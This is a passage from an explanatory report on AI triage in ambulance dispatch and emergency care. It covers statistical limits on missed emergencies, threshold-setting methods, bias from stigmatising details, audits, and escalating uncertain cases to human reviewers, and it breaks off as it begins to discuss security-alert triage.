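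The tool's confidence rating also made little difference to whether dispatchers followed its suggestions. They followed 81.7% of high-confidence suggestions, which were right 78.5% of the time, and 80.3% of low-confidence ones, which were right 67.4% of the time. All of these estimates are rough because there were so few overrides.

*AI can boost triage efficiency in emergency departments, Mount Sinai finds*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports a larger study that compared a model's forecasts of hospital admission with those of more than 500 nurses over nearly 50,000 visits. Human judgement also added little here, as combining the nurses' forecasts with the model's did not significantly improve accuracy. But predicting who will be admitted is a different task from deciding who needs help first.

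The early warning score is a questionable measure of who most needed the ambulance. A patient with a broken hip or an early stroke can have normal vital signs, so sending the ambulance to her before a man with a fever could count as a dispatcher's error. The measure may also favour the tool, because the tool's developers weighted the four outcomes it predicts to make the combined risk score behave like the early warning score. The tool tended to prioritise patients with fever or difficulty breathing more than dispatchers did, and these symptoms directly raise the early warning score. The trial found a similar improvement on a second measure, based on what crews and hospitals did for the patients, but that measure consisted of the same outcomes the model was trained to predict.

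The weakest premise is that the trial's situations were like those in which a service would want to allow overrides. All the patients were low priority, so the trial did not test overrides for a suspected heart attack. Dispatchers also had to exclude any situation in which a patient's location or surroundings would determine the decision. The tool may lack these facts, and they give people the best reason to override it. The remaining overrides were mostly second opinions about clinical risk.

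The decision in MADLAD was also unusual, because a dispatcher who overrode the tool moved one patient ahead of another. Counting correct choices is a reasonable way to judge that kind of decision. Most overrides instead raise or lower the response for a single patient, and sending too little help is then worse than sending too much. If it is 20 times worse, the threshold rule favours sending more help than the AI recommends whenever the patient has more than a 1 in 21 chance of needing it. A dispatcher whose upward overrides were wrong 90% of the time could therefore still be doing more good than harm, at least while there are enough ambulances.

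The results therefore count against overrides in which a person reassesses a low-priority patient's clinical risk using much the same information as the tool. They give little reason to forbid overrides based on a fact the tool lacks, or overrides that raise the priority of patients who may be seriously ill.

### Designing the right to override

A service could ask anyone who overrides the AI to record the information it missed, such as "patient outdoors" or "caller rang back". Staff should be able to upgrade a response without permission, because delay could defeat the purpose of the upgrade. For downgrades, the service could require a second person to agree. The override form has to be very short, or busy staff will follow the AI just to avoid filling it in.

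Staff also need to be able to work without the AI. In the Copenhagen trial, the model processed only 74.7% of calls because its servers were overloaded. People who have learned only to confirm its suggestions may do badly when the model is down.

The Oslo interviews suggest that a formal right to override helps little if staff expect blame only when they depart from the protocol. Managers should review not only overrides but also cases in which someone followed the AI and the patient came to harm, and tell staff what happened to the patients in both. The service can then compare the harm that each type of override prevented with the harm it caused, and withdraw permission for those that do more harm than good.

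## Setting an upper limit on harmful errors

Overrides will not catch every wrong category, so a service also needs to know how many dangerous errors may remain. A measured error rate covers only the cases tested. A service that wants to promise it will miss at most 5% of emergencies needs a way to turn test results into a limit on future errors.

### No misses in 26 emergencies

Zhou and Li (2026), in *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries*, tested language models on 300 messages patients had sent to an online medical service. The models assigned each message to self-care, a routine appointment, review by a clinician within 24–48 hours, or emergency care. An error counted as severe under-triage if the model chose a category at least two levels too low. The four leading models made no such error on the 26 emergencies.

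The paper gives a 95% interval of 0% to 0% for this rate. The interval comes from bootstrapping, which redraws the test cases at random many times and recalculates the result. If the original cases contain no errors, every redraw contains none, so the interval cannot reflect any uncertainty. Zhou and Li warn that the zero does not guarantee safety.

An exact binomial bound shows how much doubt remains. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* independent emergencies is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

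upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 26 emergencies, the bound is 10.9%. A model that severely under-triaged about one emergency in nine would still make no such errors on this test about 5% of the time.

| Emergencies tested | Errors | Upper bound on the true rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 26 | 0 | 10.9% |
| 59 | 0 | 5.0% |
| 299 | 0 | 1.0% |
| 473 | 1 | 1.0% |

If emergencies are 5% of cases, a service would need about 6,000 cases to find 299 emergencies. Many studies have far fewer emergencies than that. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Predicting Triage in Emergency Departments* describes a model whose test set had four patients in the most urgent class. Even if a model classified all four correctly, its true error rate could still be 53%.

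Bruce (2026), in *Hospital-run AI rivals cloud models in flagging urgent portal messages*, reports a stronger result from Mass General Brigham, where GPT-5 missed none of 134 urgent messages. The upper bound on its miss rate is 2.2%, but only if the hospital had chosen GPT-5 before the test. The hospital tested six models, and the best score of the six may be partly luck. A standard correction, which divides the allowed 5% chance of error by six, raises the bound to 3.5%.

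The bound also depends on which errors count as harmful. Zhou and Li's four models recognised only 42% to 65% of the emergencies. Each model put the other 9 to 15 emergencies one level too low, which meant a wait of a day or two. The bound applies only to emergencies like those in the test. Zhou and Li used keywords to find enough urgent messages, so their sample probably contains too few patients who describe a dangerous illness in mild words.

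### Choosing a threshold with a safety margin

When a model scores each case's urgency, choosing the threshold that would have missed 5% of past emergencies does not reliably keep later misses below 5%. Tong, Feng and Li (2016) tested this method on 1,000 simulated data sets in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, and the true error rate exceeded 5% in about half of them. Some sets of past cases are easier than usual by chance, and a threshold fitted to an easy set misses too many later emergencies.

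Neyman–Pearson classification puts a cap on the more serious error and then keeps the other kind as rare as it can. Tong and colleagues' version works with any model that produces a score. Applied to triage, it has five steps:

1. Choose the limit, such as 5% of emergencies missed, and the acceptable risk of breaking it, such as 5%.
2. Set aside half of the known emergencies, and train the model on the other half together with the non-emergencies.
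3. Score the emergencies that were set aside, and sort them from lowest to highest.
4. Find the largest number of misses that a model with a true miss rate of 5% would stay within no more than 5% of the time.
5. Set the threshold so that exactly that number of the sorted emergencies fall below it.

With 199 emergencies set aside, at most four misses are allowed. A model with a true miss rate of 5% would miss four or fewer 2.7% of the time, but five or fewer 6.4% of the time, which is too often. The threshold is therefore the fifth-lowest score. With fewer than 59 emergencies, the method cannot support a 5% limit, because even zero misses would not be strong enough evidence.

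The safety margin increases false alarms. When Tong and colleagues used the method to identify high-risk tumours among 498 samples of a childhood cancer, it usually kept the measured miss rate below the limit but labelled more of the tumours that were not high-risk as high-risk. The choice of limit still depends on the relative harm of the two errors.

Trying many thresholds or rules on the same data weakens the result, as it did with the six models in Boston. *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms* (2026) describes a system that sorts intensive care alarms and may silence some of them, with a 5% limit on harmful errors. Each additional candidate rule required a larger statistical correction, and at first only 1 of 15 splits of the data yielded a rule that passed. When the researchers narrowed down the candidates on separate data first, 8 of the 15 splits did. The system then silenced 1.5% of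 genuine alarms.

### A limit on the average

Conformal risk control makes a weaker promise and needs less data. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, start with *n* past cases and a loss for each one. R is the average loss at a given threshold, B is the largest loss that one case can have, and α is the limit. The service chooses the least cautious threshold that satisfies:

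*n*/(*n* + 1) × R + B/(*n* + 1) ≤ α

Suppose again that a service has 199 known emergencies that it did not use for training. A missed emergency has a loss of 1 and a recognised one has a loss of 0, so B is 1. The condition becomes (misses + 1) ÷ 200 ≤ 5%, so the threshold may miss at most 9 of the 199.

The extra 1 stands for the next emergency, which the formula counts as missed. If the next emergency is drawn from the same population as the past ones, it is equally likely to be any of the 200. At most 10 of the 200 count as missed, so the chance of missing the next one is at most 5%.

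This method allows 9 misses where the Neyman–Pearson method allowed 4, because it limits the miss rate to 5% only on average, across all the sets of past cases a service might have drawn. A single service may draw an unlucky set, and if it allows all 9 misses, there is about a 46% chance that its true miss rate is above 5%. The Neyman–Pearson method keeps that chance below 5%, so it is the better basis for a promise to the public.

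In *RetinaGuard* (2026), a system that screens eye images for several diseases, the rate of unsafe decisions varied around its 5% target. It was 5.5% in the main test. Over many random re-splits of the data, it averaged 4.9% but exceeded 6.9% in a tenth of them. The 5.5% is a share of all patients. The system accepted only 37.7% of cases without referral, so about 15% of the accepted cases were unsafe.

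Losses can also vary with the severity of the error. In an earlier example, giving an emergency the minor response did 100 units of harm and giving it the urgent response did 20. Dividing both by 100, so that the worst error has a loss of 1, gives losses of 1 and 0.2. The 199 emergencies could then include 5 of the worst errors and 20 of the milder ones, for a total loss of 9.

The method has conditions that a service could easily break. A more cautious threshold must never increase the loss for any case. This holds if the loss counts only missed emergencies, but not if it also includes the harm of false alarms, which increase as the threshold becomes more cautious. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that without this condition the true loss can come arbitrarily close to its maximum. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) states that the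 most cautious setting must also meet the target and that the model must stay fixed. If the developer updates the model, the service must recalculate the threshold.

### Who the limit protects

A 5% limit on missed emergencies applies to the average across patients, so some patients can have a higher chance of being missed. Suppose that 90% of emergencies involve patients who describe their symptoms clearly, and the system misses 3% of these emergencies. It could miss 23% of the rest and still average 5%. *Quantifying central canal stenosis prediction uncertainty in SpineNet with conformal prediction* describes the same limitation in a related method for reading spinal scans, whose guarantee holds on average but may fail for particular groups of patients.

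A service can calculate a threshold for each group and use the most cautious one for everybody. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that this keeps several risks below their limits at once. But each group's threshold has to be calculated from emergencies in that group. With fewer than 19, the conformal condition can't be met at 5% even if the classifier missed none of them, and the only setting left is the urgent response for everyone. That may be acceptable for a small group, but it would overwhelm a service that divided its patients into dozens of small groups.

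It also matters whether the limit applies to emergencies or to all cases, because a low error rate across all cases can hide many missed emergencies. *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (2026) compares a single threshold calculated from all patients with separate thresholds for patients who did and did not have the dangerous event. When the data include too few dangerous events, the separate thresholds release no one as low-risk, which reveals a shortage of data that the single threshold would conceal.

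A limit calculated from emergencies alone also has the advantage of holding if emergencies become more common but otherwise look the same. But the number of missed patients still rises. At a 5% miss rate, a service misses 2.5 patients per 1,000 calls when 5% of calls are emergencies and 5 per 1,000 when 10% are.

If the emergencies change, the limit may fail. Angelopoulos and colleagues offer a correction that gives more weight to past cases of the kinds that have become more common. The service has to know or estimate those weights, and a new disease has no past cases to weight. Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, found that language models held up better than conventional machine learning when the patients differed from the training data or information was missing. That is a reason to prefer language models, but it does not guarantee that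 harmful errors will stay within the limit.

A service can watch for such drift by checking how many recent emergencies the system missed, though small numbers make this slow. Suppose it confirms 60 emergencies a month and investigates whenever the system missed seven or more of them. If the true miss rate is still 5%, that will happen in about 3% of months. If the rate has doubled to 10%, it will happen in only 39% of months, so the service may take several months to notice.

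Few published triage models come with the figures needed to set a limit on harmful errors. *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning* found that researchers often failed to report how models performed at the thresholds hospitals would use, and that few had tested their models at other sites. It recommends checking each model's accuracy by patient group before routine use.

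### Details that move a patient down the queue

A service may not think to check the groups at risk. In October 2026, news outlets reported that stigmatising details in a patient's record can make AI triage less safe. The reports are based on *Outcome-grounded effect of clinically stigmatizing information on large language model emergency triage prioritization*, a paper by Philip Jarrett and colleagues in npj Digital Medicine.

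*Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (2026), UT Southwestern's own account of the study, describes how researchers used records from two American emergency departments to pair patients who had seemed about equally ill on arrival. They asked three open language models which patient in each pair was more likely to deteriorate and should go first. The models did much better than chance. The researchers then added a detail, such as a history of psychiatric emergencies, and asked again.

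*Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first* (Alexander, 2026) gives the main figures from 221,556 comparisons covering 18 kinds of detail. Describing the patient who later deteriorated as a frequent visitor switched the model's choice away from that patient in up to 9.4% of comparisons. Mentioning a psychiatric history did so in up to 9.5%. Race, language and insurance had no consistent harmful effect, so a hospital that checked only those would have missed these errors.

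Stigmatising wording did 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points more damage than neutral wording. This result is harder to interpret because some of the paired phrases differ in facts as well as tone. One pair contrasts "opioid use disorder, on maintenance therapy" with "active IV drug use, heroin, last use today". A doctor would also treat those patients differently, although recent injecting is a reason to worry more about infection, not less. The models also compared only two patients at a time, and the effects varied widely between models.

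Zhang (2026), in *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables*, tested one small, older model, GPT-4o-mini, on 220 emergency visits. Zhang wrote favourable and unfavourable versions of 32 descriptions, about things such as housing, insurance and missed appointments, and added them to each patient's complaint and vital signs. The average ESI level differed significantly between the two versions for 24 of the 32 descriptions, when chance alone would produce one or two such results.

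Some of these shifts may be reasonable. One unfavourable description is that the patient left hospital within the past two weeks, which could well affect how urgent a new symptom is. But even a sensible clue can cause problems. The model treated arrival by ambulance as a sign of severity, and White patients were more likely than Black patients of the same acuity to have arrived that way. A model that relies on this clue will tend to give White patients more urgent levels.

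A hospital can run a similar test on its own system. It can take past emergencies that the system classified correctly, add or remove one detail at a time, and count how many drop below the threshold.

### Misses that nobody records

All of these calculations start from known emergencies, but the service may never learn of a patient who was given the lowest category and then recovered or died at home. The known cases will therefore leave out the patients the system is worst at recognising, and a threshold based on known emergencies will look safer than it is.

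Low-priority patients also get fewer of the checks that would expose an error. *Beyond Vital Signs* (2026) followed 10,792 adults whom nurses at two Korean hospitals had assigned to the two least urgent levels. About 80% had no recorded oxygen level, and a similar share had no early warning score. Staff later moved 8.7% of the patients to a more urgent level, nearly all of them to the middle one. Some of those patients may have got worse after arrival. Other patients who stayed at the low levels may have needed a higher one but not received it because staff had no measurement to prompt a reassessment.

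Relying on staff to report errors is not enough. Packendorff, Magnusson and colleagues (2024), in *Adaption of a trigger tool to identify harmful incidents*, cite estimates that voluntary reports capture only 1–8% of safety incidents in hospitals. At those rates, five reported misses could mean about 60 to 500 actual misses.

A random audit doesn't depend on someone noticing an error. The service picks low-category cases at random and finds out what happened to each patient, by phoning them or checking hospital and death records. The sample has to be large. Suppose a service gives 10,000 cases a month the low category, audits 300 and finds no emergencies. Emergencies could still make up 1% of the low-category cases, or 100 patients. If the service recognised 400 emergencies that month, it may have missed as many as 100 out of 500, or 20%. To show that it missed no more than 5%, it would have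 to audit well over 1,000 cases and find no emergencies among them.

Triggers make the search more efficient. A trigger is a sign in the record that something may have gone wrong, such as an emergency department visit within 72 hours of an ambulance crew leaving the patient at home. Packendorff and colleagues developed a list of triggers for children's ambulance care and tried it on 900 random records from three Swedish services. A nurse looked for triggers, and a doctor reviewed any case with a risk of harm. Triggers were common, but the reviewers judged that only 0.4% of them involved actual harm, so counting triggers is a poor way to count errors.

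A service can combine the two methods. Suppose that 200 of the 10,000 low-category cases have a trigger, and reviewers find 10 missed emergencies among them. They also check a random 1 in 20 of the other 9,800 cases and find one more. Since they checked 1 in 20, that one represents about 20 missed emergencies, for an estimated total of about 30. Reviewing only the cases with triggers would have found about a third of that total.

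### Limits in the response table

A service can also limit the harm from each error, which helps even when its estimate of the error rate is wrong. The simplest way is to set a **minimum response** for every category, so that every patient gets some help. The lowest category could include a list of warning signs, a number to ring and a call back from a nurse.

In the earlier example with two classifiers, Classifier A gave 20 emergencies the minor response, at 100 units of harm each. If calling patients back cut that to 40 units each, the total harm would fall by 1,200 units without any change to the classifier. But the service would have to call all 6,470 patients with the minor label, so the calls would be justified only if the burden of each was less than about a fifth of a unit. One unit was the harm of giving a minor case the urgent response, and the burden of a short phone call could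 plausibly be less than a fifth of that.

The table should also contain **no irreversible step that depends on a single label**. Sending help is usually reversible. According to *Nine golden codes*, dispatchers in the East of England cancelled about 40% of air ambulance responses before the team treated anyone. A cancelled flight still keeps a team away from other patients for a while, but the service can correct the mistake as soon as someone on the ground reports back. Closing a call is harder to undo, because nobody is with the patient to notice the error. Silencing an alarm or giving a drug that causes bleeding is also harder to undo. Before any such step, the service could require a person's agreement or separate evidence, such as a measurement.

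For patients who have to wait, the table can require a **second look after a set time**. *Beyond Vital Signs* tested a model that selects low-priority patients for this second look. At the threshold the researchers highlight, it flagged 53% of the patients and caught 79% of those whom staff later moved to a higher priority. Only about one in eight flagged patients was later moved up. If the second look is just a check of pulse, breathing and oxygen, it may be simpler to check everyone than to skip about half the patients and miss about a fifth of the errors.

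The interval before a second check should depend on how quickly a misclassified patient could come to harm. A check after four hours may come too late for a patient with a torn aorta. The second check also needs new information, such as fresh vital signs or a different person's judgement, because the same model given the same facts will probably repeat its answer. As a further safeguard, the rules in Korean hospitals let staff raise a patient's triage level during a visit but never lower it, so a mistaken second check cannot downgrade a patient whose first level was correct.

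## Sending uncertain cases to a person

Besides rechecking waiting patients who already have a category, a service can hold back doubtful cases and have a person choose the category before any response is final. This helps only if the system picks out the right cases and the person decides them better than the system would have.

Abstention, deferral and escalation are overlapping terms for handling uncertain cases. In abstention, a classifier gives no category, and nobody has to take over. *Class-Conditional Conformal Triage for ICAO Face-Image Compliance under Class Imbalance* (2026), for example, describes a photo-checking system that can assign doubtful pictures to "retake". Deferral passes the decision to someone or something else, such as a nurse, a larger model or the patient. Fraile Navarro and colleagues use the label "deferred" for chatbot answers that leave the decision to the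 patient's next message. Escalation is deferral to a person or a higher level before the fixed response is final. A triage system that abstains without escalating leaves the patient with no response.

### When a review is worth its cost

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, trace the theory to a 1970 paper by Chow on classifiers that may reject a case. If every error costs 1 and a rejection costs *c*, the classifier should answer only when it is at least 1 − *c* sure. When some errors are worse than others, the rule becomes:

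escalate when the expected loss of the best automatic response > the cost of review

Suppose a missed emergency counts as a loss of 20 units, a false alarm as 1 and a review as 0.5. If a caller has an emergency with probability *p*, the ordinary response has an expected loss of 20*p* and the urgent response 1 − *p*. Both exceed the 0.5 loss from a review when *p* is between 2.5% and 50%, so the system should send those cases to a person. Without review, it should give the ordinary response below 2.5% and the urgent response above 50%. At 10%, the better automatic choice is the urgent response, with an expected loss of 0.9, so a review reduces the expected loss by 0.4 units.

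Sending the least confident cases to a person is therefore the wrong policy. A system that is 96% sure a call is minor should send it to a person, while one that is only 55% sure a call is an emergency should send the ambulance without a review. Reviews help most when the probability of an emergency is about 4.8%, where the two automatic responses are equally good. They don't help at 50%, where the system is least sure. *Accuracy Is Not Risk* (2026) describes a similar mistake in health insurance. A rule that approves a scan only when a serious diagnosis is more likely than not would deny one to a patient with three possible serious causes whose probabilities add up to 30%.

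The 2.5–50% range assumes a reviewer who is always right and always free. Here is how it changes if the reviewer gets 10% of emergencies and 10% of non-emergencies wrong, or if waiting for the review does 2 units of harm to a patient with an emergency:

| Assumption | Expected cost of review | Escalate when *p* is between |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect reviewer, no wait | 0.5 | 2.5% and 50% |
| Reviewer errs | 0.6 + 1.9*p* | 3.3% and 13.8% |
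| Patient waits | 0.5 + 2*p* | 2.8% and 16.7% |
| Both | 0.6 + 3.9*p* | 3.7% and 8.2% |

Reviewer errors and delays narrow the range of probabilities at which review is worthwhile, mostly at the high end. An immediate urgent response never misses an emergency, while a reviewer may miss one or delay help. If the reviewer misjudged 24% of emergencies and 24% of non-emergencies, review would not be worthwhile at any probability, even with no wait.

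### Learning to defer

Chow's penalty for sending a case to review is the same for every case. Mozannar and Sontag let it vary, because a reviewer may be good at some kinds of case and poor at others. When all errors count the same, the best policy is to defer a case whenever the reviewer is at least as likely as the system to classify it correctly. A case that is hard for the system may be even harder for a nurse, but a nurse who can hear the caller gasping may do better than the system even when its confidence is fairly high.

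Mozannar and Sontag's method, called learning to defer, treats "defer" as one more category. Developers train the classifier on past cases for which they have both the correct answer and the person's answer, so that it learns where the person tends to go wrong. This training matters most when the model is too simple to handle every kind of patient. In one example, there are two groups of patients, and the person classifies the larger group perfectly. A simple model trained without the deferral rule compromises between the groups and does badly on both. Training the model and the rule together allows it to leave the larger group to the person and specialise in the smaller one.

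That design would be risky for an ambulance service because, when the nurses were busy, the model could not safely take over the cases it had learned to hand to them. The method also needs records of how people decided the same kinds of case, and those records go out of date if the staff or their workload changes. Mozannar and Sontag tested it on photographs, offensive posts and chest X-rays, not on triage, and they simulated the experts for the X-rays.

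*Machine Learning–Based Text Analysis to Predict Severely Injured Patients* (Chin, Cheng and colleagues, 2022), a small study from Taipei, suggests that people and software can have different strengths. Six dispatchers and a text-based model judged 114 calls about road accidents, with similar overall accuracy (76.8% for the dispatchers and 75.0% for the model). On calls where at least five of the six dispatchers felt certain, the dispatchers were right 85.5% of the time and the model 77.5%. On the other calls, the model was right 73.6% of the time and the dispatchers 66.3%. To use this pattern, a service would have to ask dispatchers how sure they were, because the calls were grouped by the dispatchers' own certainty. The dispatchers heard each call in a synthetic voice, without the caller's tone or emotion, and picking up on these may be part of what a person adds.

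### Does the system know when it is unsure?

Escalating cases by confidence catches an error only if the system reported low confidence in that answer. Weilnhammer and colleagues asked their 15 chatbots to rate their confidence in each psychiatric triage decision. Of the 1,665 ratings, 95.6% were "high", including those for all 23 missed emergencies. A service that escalated every answer not rated "high" would have sent about 73 answers to a person and caught none of the missed emergencies. *The Value of System 1 Models in Medicine* (2026) states that the confidence language models express in text barely separates right answers from wrong ones.

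Some developers now offer decision models, which return a probability for each option on a fixed list instead of writing an answer. The escalation rule needs probabilities in this form. They are usually tested for calibration, meaning that answers given with 80% confidence should be right about 80% of the time. But good calibration is not enough, because the probabilities must also distinguish one case from another. *Native Probability Outputs for Clinical Triage* (You, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested a decision model called Jev and four general language models on patient messages from CARE-Bench. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 13 to 32 percentage points for the five models. It was only 1 point for a baseline that ignored the messages and gave every patient the same probabilities, based on how common each answer was. Despite its small gap, that baseline could not show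 which patients' cases to send to a person.

A real model can fail in nearly the same way. In *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026), a small decision model had a calibration error of only 2.5 points when asked whether patients needed immediate care, but it answered no for 85% of the cases and missed two thirds of the patients at ESI level 1. Other models answered yes to the same question for patients who were urgent but did not need resuscitation. When the researchers specified that they meant ESI level 1 only, those false alarms disappeared in all five of the larger models they retested, and accuracy rose by 15 to 25 points. A service that rewords its question therefore has to recheck its escalation thresholds.

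More encouraging results come from diagnosis. Qiu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents*, had a small model question patients in 551 simulated consultations, order tests and make a diagnosis. It was right 84.0% of the time. They then compared ways to choose the half of its diagnoses that a hospital could accept without review:

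- **Word probabilities.** The system accepted diagnoses whose wording the model had found most probable. Of these, 89.8% were right.
- **Repeated runs.** The model did each consultation five times, and the system accepted the cases with the most agreement. Of these, 98.9% were right.
- **Sufficient evidence.** The researchers hid the diagnosis and the reasoning, and had the same model rate whether the history, examination and test results were enough to support any diagnosis. Of the accepted cases, 98.9% were right, with about a fifth of the computing.

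The model also output a probability, but this was 1.0 or 0.95 in over 60% of cases, so no cut-off could divide the cases in half. With the evidence rating, 85 of the model's 88 errors fell in the half that went to clinicians. The test counted every wrong diagnosis equally, but a triage service would need to know whether the three errors that did not go to clinicians were dangerous.

Removing the last few errors takes far more reviews. In *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (2026), a system accepted its own answer when its confidence was at least 0.70. It accepted its answers for 269 of 546 hospital admissions and left 277 for review. The accepted answers were 98.5% correct and included 4 of the system's 71 errors. To avoid all errors, it could have accepted at most 69 answers, leaving 477 admissions for review, and only if someone could find the right cut-off without already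 knowing the correct answers. For two of the three systems that relied on consistency between runs, no cut-off gave an error-free set.

### Other reasons to escalate

Because a model can be confident when it is wrong, a service needs triggers that do not depend on confidence. Disagreement between models can be a trigger, but models often share errors, as the tests of rival systems showed. You et al. included 37 points at which the right step was to ask the patient for more information. Jev chose that step at 3 of them, and the other four models at 0, 3, 4 and 10. At 17 or more of the 37 points, none of the five models chose to ask.

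Missing information is better handled as a separate question. When You and colleagues asked Jev only whether it had enough information, it found 36 of the 37 points where information was missing. It also raised 53 or 54 false alarms among the other 98, depending on the answer format, so a service that escalated every flagged case would send about two thirds of all the points to a person. With a stricter threshold, chosen on other cases, Jev found 26 of the 37 and raised 15 false alarms. That would suit many services better, especially if the first step is an automatic question to the patient rather than one that takes a nurse's time.

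The list of options also matters. In a second test, on 453 health conversations, one of the three options was for cases where the need for emergency care depends on facts not yet known. Jev chose this option for 86% of the cases that physicians had assigned to it. The two sets of cases differ too much for a direct comparison, but the result suggests that a model can recognise a conditional case when the list includes a suitable option.

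**Red-flag symptoms** can trigger a review regardless of the model's confidence score. Chin and colleagues added a rule that classed a call as severe if it contained at least two of 37 keywords that the dispatchers and two emergency physicians had suggested. Sensitivity rose from 54% to 68%, and specificity fell from 87% to 78%. If the rule only triggered a review, each false alarm would lead to a few minutes of a nurse's time instead of an ambulance trip. The experts had suggested the keywords after listening to the same 114 calls, so the gain would probably be smaller on new ones. A list of red flags also fails for patients without the classic signs, including many whose psychiatric emergencies the chatbots missed.

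**Unfamiliar cases** are the hardest to catch individually, because a model can be consistently wrong about something it has never learned. Qiu and colleagues found that when liver patients' records lacked key imaging results, repeated runs could reproduce the same wrong diagnosis. They propose testing the system on each hospital department's own cases before it goes live. If the lower confidence bound for accuracy on accepted cases is below 95%, the hospital tries the five-run method, where time allows. If that fails too, a clinician reviews every case. The test led to full review for a set of cases from many specialties, on which the small model was right only 48% of the time. Testing by department protects patients from a system that does not suit the department, but it does not protect them from errors on the first cases of a new disease after the system has passed.

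### The queue for review

The diagnostic systems described above left about half of all cases for people to review. Few emergency services could employ enough people to review that share of their calls. SOS Alarm, which runs dispatch in most of Sweden's regions, employed 463 dispatchers and 37 nurses in 2015, and nurses took part in about 5% of the calls studied (Torlén Wennlund, Kurland and colleagues, 2022, *A registry-based observational study comparing emergency calls assessed by emergency medical dispatchers*).

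Waiting times rise steeply as reviewers get busy. If one nurse needs five minutes for an average case and six cases an hour arrive at random, the standard queueing formula gives an average wait of 5 minutes. At ten cases an hour, the average wait is 25 minutes, even though the nurse still has some time to spare. A manager who widens the escalation range as a precaution may therefore harm the patients who most need a quick answer. When the queue grows, the range should shrink towards 4.8%, where a perfect reviewer would save most.

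Each waiting case also needs a safe default. For an ambulance service, that could mean sending an ambulance at once and recalling it if the nurse decides it isn't needed. Suppose a recalled ambulance counts as a loss of 0.2 units, and leaving an emergency to wait counts as a loss of 2, as before. Sending first then has the lower expected loss when *p* is above about 9%, and below that the caller can wait for the nurse. If the reviewer is accurate, this policy widens the range of *p* worth escalating from 2.8–16.7% to 2.8–37.5%. Cases that wait without an ambulance need a time limit, after which the urgent response starts even if nobody has reviewed them.

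Marking a case as uncertain does not by itself send it to a person, and the confidence marks in MADLAD made little difference to what dispatchers did. *Adaptive Sequence Modeling for Progressive Emergency Medical Service Protocol Prediction* (2026) warns that ambulance crews may start to ignore a display that is always cautious, though it did not test this. A service that wants a person's judgement should hold the final category until the person has entered that judgement.

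### Do the reviewers do better?

Torlén Wennlund and colleagues provide rare evidence on what happens when a dispatcher passes a decision to someone with more training. Swedish dispatchers take a 14-week course and need no medical background. They could ask a nurse to join a call or advise by chat, and the nurse then became responsible for the priority. The researchers compared the priorities with the ambulance crews' first assessments in the first half of 2015:

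| | Dispatcher alone | With a nurse |
|---|---|---|
| Calls compared | 22,345 | 1,158 |
| Correct priority | 50.7% | 41.5% |
| Over-triage, share of all calls | 26.4% | 26.4% |
| Under-triage, share of all calls | 22.9% | 32.0% |
| Sensitivity for the most urgent patients | 54.6% | 29.6% |
| Specificity for the most urgent patients | 67.3% | 84.8% |

The study cannot show that the nurses made triage worse. SOS Alarm had no set criteria for calling a nurse, so each dispatcher decided when to ask, and probably asked about the harder calls. No dispatcher decided the same calls alone, so nobody knows whether dispatchers would have got 35% of them right, in which case the nurses helped, or 50%, in which case they did harm. The researchers point out that the five most common complaints were similar in both groups, but a complaint such as chest pain includes both easy and hard calls.

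A second selection problem is that the study included only calls that led to an ambulance. The figures therefore leave out callers whom a nurse correctly judged not to need one, as well as callers whom a nurse wrongly turned away.

Still, the table does not show that a case is safe once a nurse is involved. Among patients whom crews put in the two most urgent groups, 70% of those handled with a nurse had not received top priority. By the earlier cost figures, a reviewer with that miss rate would not be worth consulting. Those figures may be too strict here, because the second group includes patients whose condition was only potentially life-threatening.

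Reviewers can also miss more real cases than the system they check. Blomberg and colleagues found that, across all the Copenhagen calls the cardiac-arrest model processed, the model detected 85.0% of arrests and the dispatchers detected 77.5%. When dispatchers suspected an arrest, they were right 56% of the time, compared with 18% for the model. If a dispatcher had to confirm every alert before the full response went out, the service would avoid many false alarms but miss some real arrests that the model had detected.

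A service can measure this itself by fixing the triggers for escalation, then randomly sending half of the cases that meet them to a nurse and giving the other half the system's own response. This would be hard to object to for cases near the edges of the escalation range, where the two options should do about equally well.

### Oversight under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk, including those that classify emergency calls, set priorities for dispatching emergency services or triage emergency patients. The people who oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or override its output, and stop it. The Act does not require a person to review every case, so a service has to decide which cases to escalate. *Reaching the last mile?* (Marsfeldt, Kasl and colleagues,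 2026) lists the other duties for high-risk systems, including risk management, bias mitigation, logging, technical documentation, and safeguards for accuracy and cybersecurity.

Triage software can also count as high-risk because of the EU's medical device rules. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in at least class IIa, the second-lowest of four classes, and the AI Act treats medical AI in class IIa or above as high-risk. Marsfeldt and colleagues put software in class III, the strictest, if it informs decisions that could cause death or irreversible harm, or if it diagnoses or treats without clinical oversight. A developer who removes the reviewer from a triage product may therefore face a full audit that a version with clinical oversight could avoid.

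## Security alerts and other playbooks outside medicine

Lessons from medicine apply to other kinds of automated sorting only to the extent that four assumptions hold: a category selects a response, a miss does more harm than a false alarm, someone can later find out which category was right, and future cases resemble the ones used for testing. In computer security, categories select responses, but the other three assumptions hold only partly.

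### From alert to playbook

Many large organisations have a security operations centre, a team that watches their computers for signs of attack. Detection software raises an alert when activity, such as a run of failed logins, matches a rule. An analyst or an AI then decides whether the alert is worth pursuing and, if so, the type and severity of the attack. These determine which playbook is used, which might isolate a machine from the network or lock an account. If the alert looks harmless, the analyst or AI closes it.

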